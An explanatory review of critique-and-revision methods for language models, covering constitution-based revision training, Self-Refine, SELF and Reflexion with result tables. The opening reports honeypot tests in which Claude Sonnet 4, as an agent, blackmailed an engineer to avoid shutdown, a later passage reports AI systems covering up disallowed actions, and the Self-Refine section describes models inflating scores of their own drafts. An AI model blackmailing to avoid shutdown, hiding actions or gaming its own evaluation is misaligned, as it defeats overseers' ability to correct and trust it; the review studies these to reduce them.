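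Revision was still in use, however. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests called honeypots, a model acting as an autonomous agent could do something unethical to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time, averaged over three honeypots.

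The training data that worked best consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. It contained no agents and no blackmail. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to raise the share of the network that automated defences can disrupt without human approval from 10% to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number, says that operations staff and executives should be involved in the decision, and suggests letting the system take low-impact, easily reversed measures immediately.

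Claude generated these conversations. It wrote a scenario from a section of the constitution, drafted the user's message and improved the draft. It then answered with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible. The training data didn't include the temporary instruction.

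Kutasov and colleagues trained models on data produced with one of these steps left out. When they skipped improving the user's message, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full procedure's rate. When they skipped rewriting the answer, it was 19%.

| Training text | Did Claude rewrite the answers? | Misaligned behaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
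| Scenarios much like the tests, keeping only answers that resist the bait | No | 15% |
| The same, with answers written under a temporary instruction about ethics | No | About 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much text |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, first answers | No | 19% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, rewritten answers | Yes | About 1% |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence so far that training on revisions can be better than training on first answers. Zhang had no such comparison. And the reviser wasn't a stronger model, because Claude Sonnet 4 generated the data that trained Claude Sonnet 4. The first answers were already the product of an instruction to follow the constitution, yet training on them barely helped. Whatever made the difference came in with the rewriting. (Kutasov and colleagues credit the rewriting with a 19-fold reduction, which implies a final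 rate of about 1%, though their summary gives it as zero.)

These revisions probably improved the reasoning in the answers, whereas those in the original method removed the help from answers to harmful requests. A first answer to the power-grid question is unlikely to contain harmful help that needs removing. The second and third rows of the table fit this explanation. The model always resisted the bait in both, but the answers in the third row were more likely to discuss why, and training on them worked much better. However, Kutasov and colleagues print a finished answer without its draft, so readers can't see what the rewriting changed.

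Their experiment also doesn't show whether a written critique is needed. In the final step, they asked Claude to review and rewrite the conversation, but they didn't test rewriting without the review.

### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on texts other than answers. Some discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

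The training documents also go through a form of critique and revision. After Claude drafts a document, a new instance lists where the document departs from the constitution and writes an improved version. The instructions allow it to copy a good document unchanged, and two of Anthropic's five worked examples from 2022 similarly left the text as it was. A scoring step then filters out documents that still don't fit the constitution. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't train a model on the unrevised documents, so the fall to 19% is evidence that training on documents about the constitution works, but it doesn't show whether revising them helped.

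In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suggest why such documents might help. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, one set by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy tended to choose cheaper options in areas like art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The chats were compatible with either value, and the documents determined which one each copy learned.

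A revised answer that shows what to do without saying why has the same limitation as those chats. Li and colleagues found that combining training on documents with fine-tuning on example conversations cut misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither method alone achieved similar reductions. Fine-tuning on conversations that included the model's reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%, though with enough data it matched the combined training on Qwen3-32B.

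### How far the training carries over

The results from the advice data were encouraging because the data was so unlike the tests. Claude learned to counsel people in chats and then behaved better as an agent with tools and a stake in the outcome. The resulting model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment. Training on near-copies of the tests was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model trained with the newer methods.

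By December 2026, Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, writing on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, says the team has new priorities partly because it increasingly needs to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

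These incidents don't contradict the earlier results, including the fall from 19% to about 1%, because they didn't test training on revised answers. Kutasov and colleagues also measured transfer mainly on three invented scenarios, with mid-sized and small Claude models, and they warn that their tests could miss other failures. The incidents are a good reason not to assume a similar fall in situations nobody has tested.

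## How does Self-Refine revise a draft, and which drafts did it improve?

Self-Refine uses critique and revision to improve a model's current answer without any training, whereas Anthropic used them to produce training data. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Scores rose on six of the tasks and hardly changed on maths.

### Three prompts to one model

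Self-Refine sends three kinds of prompt to the same model, each with worked examples of the step it asks for. The first gives the task and asks for a draft. The second shows the task and the latest draft and asks for feedback, which is Self-Refine's word for a critique. The third shows the task with every draft and critique so far and asks for a better draft. With M for the model, p for the fixed part of each prompt and ‖ for joining pieces of text, the steps are

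y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

cₜ = M(p_feedback ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ c₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ cₜ).

The program repeats the second and third steps up to four times, so one answer can take up to nine calls to the model. It stops earlier if the feedback indicates, for example with a high score, that the draft is good enough. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt, which is meant to keep the model from repeating its mistakes.

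In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. Its draft adds them one at a time in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better, and the next draft uses the formula. Madaan and colleagues want feedback to be specific, meaning that it identifies what to change (the loop), and actionable, meaning that it proposes a change (the formula). The model learns to write such feedback only from the worked examples in the prompt.

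### What improved

The table gives each model's score before and after Self-Refine.

| Task | What the score measures | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | % of comparisons won | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | % of comparisons won | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | % of comparisons won | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
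| Making code readable | % of variables with suitable names | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Making code faster | % of programs optimised | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Using 20 to 30 given words (constrained generation) | % coverage | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | % solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

In the first three rows, a judge compared the first draft with the refined one. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies won 74.6% of the comparisons and its first drafts won the other 25.4%, so the 49.2-point difference is the gap between their win rates. The 8.7 points for faster code are an increase in the share of programs optimised. The abstract's average improvement of about 20% combines both kinds of measurement.

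The judge in these rows was also a language model. Madaan and colleagues judged some outputs blind, and they too preferred the refined text. For GPT-4's dialogue replies, they chose the refined version 54% of the time and the first draft 16%, and had no preference in 30% of cases.

Self-Refine improved sentiment reversal less than the scores suggest. According to an automatic classifier, 100% of GPT-3.5's first drafts had the required sentiment when the target was positive, and 92% did when it was negative. Refinement raised the 92% only to 93.6%. It mostly made the sentiment more intense, for example by changing "disappointing" food to "utterly terrible", and the judge's instructions favoured more extreme and less boring reviews.

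### Why maths did not improve

ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. A wrong solution can look consistent line by line, and if the feedback identifies no error, the model has nothing to revise. *ATLAS* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a version of Self-Refine that stops when the feedback is positive. On most questions, it stopped after a single feedback call.

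Madaan and colleagues also ran the maths test with oracle labels, so that the model revised only answers known to be wrong. GPT-3.5 then rose to 68.9%, ChatGPT to 76.2% and GPT-4 to 93.8%. The main text describes these gains as "5%+", but the largest is 4.8 points. Since the labels prevent the model from spoiling right answers, the scores imply fix rates of about 13%, 6% and 13%. Most wrong answers therefore survived even when the program insisted on revising them. Overlooking errors was only part of the difficulty, because the labels decided when to revise but the model still had to work out what was wrong. (An appendix describes the maths loop as using the correct labels without limiting this to the oracle experiment, so it isn't certain that the main maths scores are free of them.)

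An analysis of 35 failures in maths and code optimisation also suggests that poor feedback was the main cause. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed a bad fix in 61%, while the model misapplied a good suggestion in only 6%. Of 35 successes, a third came despite partly incorrect feedback. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) similarly describes earlier work on code repair in which models gained little from repairing their own programs because their feedback was poor. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), however, cites evidence that models can keep wrong answers even after targeted critiques written with access to the correct answers.

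### How much the feedback and the extra rounds contribute

To test the feedback step, Madaan and colleagues replaced the specific feedback with generic remarks such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or had the model rewrite its draft without feedback. The last column repeats the first-draft scores for comparison.

| Task and model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback | First draft |
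|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 |
| Reversing sentiment, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 | 11.4 |
| Inventing an acronym, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 | 41.6 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that specific, actionable feedback is important, but only the sentiment task supports this strongly. In the acronym task, specific feedback beat generic feedback by about six acronyms out of 250, and rewriting without any feedback achieved over 40% of the full gain. In the sentiment task, rewriting without feedback scored zero. Something besides the lack of feedback probably went wrong there, because a rewrite that didn't help should have scored about as well as the first draft.

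A 2026 ablation in *Refining Over Resampling* found that an explicit critique helped in most settings and helped the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, most. That model's score rose from 55.6% to 58.0% on MATH500. It also rose from 0% to 6.67% on AIME25, a set of competition problems, but that is a gain of only two problems out of 30. Bai and colleagues likewise found that critiques improved the revisions of small models more than those of large ones.

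Later rounds brought smaller gains than the first. Averaged over the three models, the share of programs optimised rose from 22.0% to 27.0%, 27.9% and 28.8% over three rounds, and the score for constrained generation rose from 29.0% to 40.3%, 46.7% and 49.7%. On acronyms, quality went up and down. In one case the model scored its four attempts 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, as pronunciation and spelling improved and then got worse again between attempts. For this task, Self-Refine returns the attempt with the highest score instead of the last one.

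A stronger model stops making changes even sooner. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, without written critiques. With random variation switched off, it stopped changing an abstract after 2.6 rounds on average. No people judged the abstracts, but another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged ten of them and preferred the final version every time. It also gave the tenth revisions a higher average score for style than the first revisions (5.0 against 4.1), which seems a large difference given how few words changed between them.

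In one test, ChatGPT wrote four drafts without feedback, and human judges preferred the Self-Refine output to all four. This is good evidence that refinement does more than give the model extra attempts, although the loop can use over twice as many calls as writing four drafts.

Self-Refine also needs a capable model. Vicuna-13B, an open model trained on chat conversations, wrote reasonable first drafts but often couldn't produce feedback in the required format. Even when Madaan and colleagues supplied the feedback, Vicuna tended to repeat its draft or invent a conversation instead of revising. When ChatGPT wrote the feedback and revised Vicuna's drafts, the maths score rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. But ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the same problems from scratch, so starting from a bad draft seems to have made it less accurate.

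### Did the first drafts get a fair chance?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that Self-Refine's first prompt for constrained generation didn't clearly ask the model to use all the given words, but the feedback prompt asked which words were missing. Part of the improvement could therefore come from making that requirement clear.

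Huang and colleagues reran the task with a later version of ChatGPT. With the original prompts, Self-Refine used seven calls and raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, compared with the published rise from 44.0 to 67.0. They then made the first prompt clearer by telling the model to include "*ALL*" of the words. The first draft, which takes one call, now scored 81.8, and applying Self-Refine to it lowered the score to 75.1.

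For this task the criticism is convincing. The fall to 75.1 is less conclusive because the two prompts didn't match. The new first prompt asked for a paragraph, while the old refinement prompt asked the model to improve a "sentence" and gave short sentences as examples. Those examples may have led the model to shorten its text and lose words.

Dialogue, where GPT-4 had its largest margin, has a similar problem that Huang and colleagues don't discuss. The prompt for the first draft lists ten desirable traits of a reply, but explains "interesting" as "The response is not interesting" and "engaging" as "not very engaging". One of its worked examples answers a question about why kebabs are special with "That's just the way it is", which scores only 17 out of 30 in the feedback prompt. GPT-4 was therefore given a poor reply to imitate in its first drafts, which probably accounts for some of its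 margin.

The results for faster code are more convincing. The first prompt already included pairs of slow and fast programs, which made the goal clear, and the gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were statistically significant. Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction may also work for style and safety, where models judge their own answers better than they do on reasoning tasks.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 newer models on 1,000 difficult problems, from maths to law, and graded their answers against checklists. When the models revised without guidance over five rounds, the share of answers meeting every checklist item changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, went from 29.5% to 31.3%. When it received the checklist before revising, it reached 75.8%.

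Lee and colleagues conclude that some models can revise well but struggle to identify what needs fixing. That fits the failures in Self-Refine. However, the first answers again came from a prompt without the checklist, and a model that had it from the start might have reached a similar score without any revision. Many of the checklists also came from reference answers, so they may have revealed part of the solution.

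### When the model marks its own work

Self-Refine uses the model's scores to decide when to stop and, for acronyms and dialogue, which draft to return. A worked example in the acronym prompt shows how this can go wrong. It replaces CSCE with CSCLE and raises the total score from 20 to 23 out of 25. The entire gain is in the "well-known" category, where the first acronym gets 2 out of 5 and the second gets 5, even though the comments say that neither is well known. In effect, the example teaches the model to give a revision a higher score for no reason.

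In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of inflation. They defined a model's self-bias as the average difference between the score it gives its own output and the output's true quality. Translation scores ran from −25 to 0 (perfect). A graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models before and after ten rounds of refinement. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while quality did not measurably improve.

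One sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes but no longer do. GPT-4 translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which reverses the meaning. In its first revision, it changed "without diabetes" to "healthy" and "added" to "clarified". In the second, it changed those words to "non-diabetic" and "elaborated". GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, but the human score stayed at −11.

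Part of this growth in bias comes from the procedure. Xu and colleagues accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. If the model's scores contain random errors, this rule favours revisions that the model happens to overrate, even if the model has no preference for its own writing. A second experiment gives better evidence of such a preference: GPT-4 and Gemini underrated another system's translations but overrated paraphrases they had written in their own style, although the paraphrases were worse.

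Larger versions of Llama 2 showed less self-bias, but *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites findings that a model's preference for its own outputs grows with size and performance. The two measures differ, since a strong model may prefer its own answer to another model's because its own is better.

Sharing a conversation history between author and judge may inflate scores, as may the model's own preferences. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge of college application essays for five rounds. The judge's scores rose well above human readers' scores, which fell in the last round. When GPT-3.5 judged the same essays one at a time, without the history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds.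 GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did.

This is somewhat reassuring for the basic form of Self-Refine, in which the feedback step receives only the latest draft and the refinement step gets the whole history. But the acronym prompt puts drafts and scores in one continuous text, which is closer to what misled GPT-3.5.

Models don't seem more likely to reject corrections to a draft because they wrote it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, offered four mid-tier models edits that a program had confirmed to be improvements, such as adding a required word. Models rejected 15.3% of the edits to their own drafts, while models that hadn't written the drafts rejected 20.4% of the same edits. With only 85 drafts, the difference could be due to chance. The edits were also small and mechanical, so the result may not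 carry over to essays or translations, where taste matters more.

### From prompts to training data

Vicuna-13B failed at Self-Refine because it couldn't follow the feedback and refinement prompts. Within months, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *SELF*, trained its smaller relative Vicuna-7B to carry out these steps. The model answered questions, and GPT-4 wrote a critique and a revision of each answer. They then trained Vicuna on three targets at once, minimising

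−[log π(c | x, y₀) + log π(y₁ | x, y₀, c) + β log π(y₁ | x)].

The first term trains the model to critique, the second to revise using a critique, and the third to give the improved answer directly. The constant β sets the weight of the third term.

After this preparation, Vicuna answered new questions and criticised and revised its answers without GPT-4. It discarded the revisions it judged inadequate and trained on the rest, paired with the original questions. It went through this cycle three times, also training on GPT-4's earlier critiques and revisions to preserve its ability to criticise and revise. The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K.

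| Training | First answer | After one self-revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4's revisions only | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4's critiques and revisions | 25.4% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus one cycle on its own revisions | 27.7% | 29.3% |
| Two cycles | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| Three cycles | 29.6% | 31.3% |

Well over half of the 13-point gain in first answers came from imitating GPT-4's revisions, which is ordinary distillation from a stronger model. Adding the critiques changed first answers by less than a point, but self-revision, which had slightly lowered scores, now raised them by 2.9 points. The three cycles then added 4.3 points to first answers, and as those answers improved, the gain from revising them fell to 1.7 points.

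Only 29.9% of the revised answers Vicuna generated as training data in the first cycle were correct. Vicuna's own filtering raised this to 44.1% and cut the data from about 4,000 examples to 1,800, so most of the answers it learned from were still wrong. Filtering improved the trained model only slightly, from 26.9% to 27.7%. Lu and colleagues' ablation doesn't include a model trained on unrevised answers that passed the same filter, so it is unclear how much the revising contributed.

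Letting a model choose its own training data can also reinforce its misjudgements. Xu and colleagues had Llama 2-7B translate each sentence up to 32 times and pick the version it rated highest. It overrated its translations by 8.8 points when it produced one per sentence and by 20.9 points when it produced 32.

*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) adds a judging step to refinement and turns the results into preference data for fine-tuning. To reduce the judge's biases, it swaps the order of the answers and penalises long ones. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) describes several projects that avoid self-judgement by training models on pairs of bad and good answers, where the good answer comes from a stronger model or an answer key.

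## How does Reflexion turn a failed attempt into a lesson?

Self-Refine barely improved performance on maths because the model nearly always judged its own solution to be fine. Reflexion gives that judgement to a separate evaluator, and the agent writes a reflection and tries again only if the evaluator reports a failure. In 2023, Shinn and colleagues reported large gains on household tasks, questions about Wikipedia and most of their programming tests. Later researchers compared Reflexion with simply trying again and found mixed results.

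### The loop

Reflexion has three components. The actor is a language model that attempts the task. For tasks with several steps it uses ReAct, a prompt format in which the model alternates between written thoughts and actions and reads the result of each action. The evaluator scores the attempt, often just as a pass or a fail. After a failure, the self-reflection model, which is also a prompted language model, reads the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection. With A, E and R for these components, x for the task and mₜ for the memory at attempt t, the steps are

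τₜ = A(x, mₜ)

rₜ = E(τₜ)

sₜ = R(τₜ, rₜ, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = the most recent reflections in mₜ and sₜ,

where τₜ is the record of the attempt, rₜ the score and sₜ the reflection. The memory starts empty. It holds one reflection in the programming tests and three in the others, so that the prompt doesn't get too long. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the attempts run out. In programming, the prompt also includes the previous program and its test results, so the model revises its code instead of starting from nothing.

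One of the paper's examples comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, finds a mug on desk 1 and picks it up. The description of desk 1 also lists a lamp, but the agent overlooks it and goes to desk 2, which has none. It still declares that it has found a lamp and tries twice to use it, but nothing happens and the attempt fails.

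In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there first. On the second attempt it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

The reflection helped because it included the lamp's location, and the simulator puts everything back in the same place for each attempt. Shinn and colleagues present this as a correction of inefficient planning, but the order of the steps wasn't the problem, since the agent took the mug first again in the successful attempt.

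The reflection in another example is even less useful. The question is which role an actor in the film *Grown-Ups* was best known for in the comedy series *'Allo 'Allo!*. The agent looks up Gorden Kaye, who wasn't in the film, and gets the answer wrong. In its reflection, the agent recommends searching for Gorden Kaye again. On the next attempt it searches for Sam Kelly instead and gets the answer right. So a success that follows a reflection is weak evidence that the reflection caused it.

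### Why "reinforcement learning" is an analogy

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy is its way of choosing actions. Shinn and colleagues count the weights and the memory together as the policy, but change only the memory. They compare a reflection to a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight during training.

A reflection is only loosely comparable to a gradient update. Training programs estimate a gradient from the rewards, and a small enough step along the true gradient raises the expected reward. A reflection is the model's guess about what went wrong, and Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that success isn't guaranteed. The lesson also lasts for only one task, so an agent that has learned where a lamp is starts the next task with an empty memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Reflexion's memory as "just a text file of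 self-critiques". Later methods such as *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) do use reflections to train the weights.

### Where the score comes from

The results depend on the evaluator, which differs by task. All HotPotQA and programming results in this table are for GPT-4.

| Task | How the program detects failure | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
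|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | Hand-written rule | About 75% | 97% |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, agent searches Wikipedia | Comparison with the true answer | 39% | 51% |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, passages supplied | Comparison with the true answer | 68% | 80% |
| HumanEval, Python | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | Tests the model wrote | 60.0% | 68.0% |
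| MBPP, Python | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | Tests the model wrote | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Hard LeetCode problems, Python | Tests the model wrote | 7.5% | 15.0% |

ALFWorld reports when a task is complete, but not when an attempt has gone wrong. Shinn and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as failed if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts.

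The agent without Reflexion also got a fresh start whenever the rule detected a failure, but it wrote no reflections. It stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished about 22 points lower. This is the paper's best evidence that reflections help, because both agents had the same signal and the same chance to try again. According to Shinn and colleagues, the memory helped agents correct an early mistake in a long attempt and search a room thoroughly over several attempts. Searching thoroughly was mostly a matter of remembering where they had already looked.

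Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at each of 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They suggest that WebShop requires more exploration than ALFWorld because the agent has to come up with new search terms, while in ALFWorld it can see which actions are available.

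### When the model writes its own tests

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems. Hidden tests determine the final score, and the agent can submit only one program per problem. GPT-4 writes up to six tests of its own to find errors before submitting. If a program fails any of them, GPT-4 reflects and tries again.

These tests can pass incorrect programs or fail correct ones. On MBPP in Python, 16.3% of the programs that passed them were incorrect, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues blame this difference for the fall from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, since the agent stops and submits as soon as its tests pass.

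That explains why Reflexion gained little on MBPP, but not why it lowered the score. An agent without Reflexion would have submitted the same incorrect programs. For the score to fall, revision must have broken some correct programs, unless the difference is due to chance. The paper reports that 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests were correct, against 40% on HumanEval, which suggests how this could happen. Shinn and colleagues consider such false alarms less harmful, because the model may realise that the test is wrong and keep its code. It may not have done so often enough on MBPP.

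They also tested the contributions of the tests and the reflections separately, on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into the programming language Rust.

| Does the model write and run tests? | Does it write reflections? | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests, the model couldn't detect when a program was correct, so it kept revising until it ran out of attempts, breaking some correct programs. With tests but no reflections, it could detect failures, but its changes didn't fix them. Reflexion needed both tests and reflections in this experiment, but the evidence is weak because each eight-point difference is only four problems.

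Reflexion also needs a capable model. StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, solved an average of 26% of the Python problems in HumanEval over eight runs, both with and without Reflexion.

### The objection about oracle labels

On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, Reflexion relied on oracle labels, so the agent learned when its answer was wrong but never saw the correct one.

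In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. The model answers Doherty, which is wrong. On its next attempt, it counts seven bands for each of them but concludes that Craig has been in more. The equal counts don't support that answer, but with only two candidates, knowing that the first is wrong is enough to identify the right one.

Huang and colleagues tested how much the labels matter, using the same 100 questions and Reflexion's prompt but no Wikipedia search. When the label determined whether GPT-4 tried again, its score rose from 49% to 59%. When GPT-4 had to decide whether to keep its answer, its score stayed at 49% after one round and fell to 43% after two. GPT-3.5's score rose from 26% to 29% with the label and fell to 25% without it. Huang and colleagues consider 100 questions too few for a detailed analysis, and the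 changes for GPT-3.5 are too small to draw conclusions from. Still, the GPT-4 result agrees with their maths results, where revision helped only when labels kept the model from changing correct answers.

A larger test used 500 HotPotQA questions and three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, found that a version of Reflexion that stopped at the true answer raised accuracy from 38.3% to 46.0%, using about five times as much text. Taking the most common of three independent answers reached 44.4% with about three times as much text and no labels. (Simhadri describes voting as the more expensive of the two, but the paper's results show the opposite.)

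Reflexion gained more on FEVER, where the agent decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Accuracy rose from 62.2% to 78.4%, while voting reached 63.3%. Simhadri suggests that reflection helps the agent check evidence. But the agent had up to seven attempts and the program stopped at the first right answer, so an agent that gave the three possible answers in turn would have scored 100%.

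Many tasks, however, provide a real failure signal without an answer key. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* gives the examples of checking whether a request to another program returns a valid response, whether an equation comes to the required number, and whether code runs. Huang and colleagues recommend using such signals when they exist. Unit tests that specify what a program should do can show that it is wrong, and the error messages can help locate the fault. ALFWorld's completion signal is also legitimate, because a robot can often detect whether it has finished a job without knowing in advance how to do it.

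These signals vary in quality. Code can run without errors and still give wrong results, and a question about an actor's best-known role comes with no signal. Reflexion also assumes that the agent can start again. The simulator puts the mug back, but an agent that buys the wrong product in a real shop may not be able to undo the purchase.

### Is a reflection better than another try?

A real failure signal resolves the objection about labels, but also makes plain retrying possible. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, compared Reflexion with plain retrying on HumanEval. Their retry method ran GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when a program passed the example tests supplied with the problem. In a variant, they gradually raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. The scores are averages over five runs.

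| Method | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| Retry | 92.0% | 88.8% |
| Retry with rising temperature | 93.2% | 90.6% |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | 80.2% |

Reflexion did worse than a single attempt with both models, and it cost over 50% more than retrying with rising temperature. The comparison with retrying may be unfair to Reflexion, because its code has the model write its own tests, which are probably less reliable than the supplied examples. But the single attempt had no such advantage, since it used no tests to decide when to stop. The single-attempt scores are well above the 80.1% that Shinn and colleagues used as their baseline, so part of their 11-point gain may have come from a low starting score. In 2026, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* still calls the original 91% "striking" and gives the 80% for comparison.

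Tests on newer models are more favourable. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six attempts at each task in WebShop and MiniWoB, a set of small tasks on web pages. The first attempt was the same for both methods.

| Model | MiniWoB, retry → Reflexion | WebShop, retry → Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% → 88.9% | 45% → 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% → 85.9% | 39% → 55% |
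| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% → 81.2% | 50% → 46% |

The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano is too large to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 25 points). Reflection can therefore help on WebShop, although in 2023 it had seemed that it couldn't, but the benefit depends on the model.

Bai, Miao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on two of the original benchmarks. On HotPotQA, the agent got 36% of the questions right at first. After five attempts, it reached 49% with reflections and 50% without. This conflicts with the original paper, in which retrying without reflections didn't solve any question the agent had failed at first. On ALFWorld, the agent reached 76.1% with reflections and 74.6% without after six attempts. Shinn and colleagues reported 97%, but they used a different model and allowed twice as many attempts.

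Although the totals were similar, the agent solved different tasks with and without reflections. With them, it solved 15 ALFWorld tasks that it missed by retrying alone, but it missed 13 others that retrying alone solved. In runs that sometimes withheld the reflections, the agent exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions in about 38% of its ALFWorld attempts without reflections and 11% with them, and no exact repeat succeeded. But a reflection can also commit the agent to a wrong explanation. In one WebShop task, the agent with reflections failed all six attempts, while the agent without them tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt.

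If both problems are real, a mixture of attempts with and without reflections should do better. Withholding the reflections from a random quarter of later attempts did give the highest ALFWorld score, 81.3%, but its lead over the other two conditions at the end of the experiment could be due to chance.

### Do agents stop making the same mistake?

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a task with many possible answers. The models had to come up with trick questions for a psychological test without reusing any from its published versions. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right one is 5. Three language models judged the results, and their verdicts agreed only moderately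 with those of human raters.

In three conditions, when a question failed, the model wrote itself advice and used it to try again. The advice took the form of keywords, an explanation or step-by-step instructions, depending on the condition. In a fourth condition, the model tried again without advice. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, averaged over the four conditions. When a second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way as the first in 85% of cases (484 of 567).

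That 85% is a share of only the failed second attempts. Chance alone would have produced about 75%, because a few kinds of failure, such as reusing or slightly changing a published question, were so common. The figure also includes the plain retries. Without them it is 84%, compared with 89% for the retries, and Weatherhead and colleagues found no reliable difference between the conditions.

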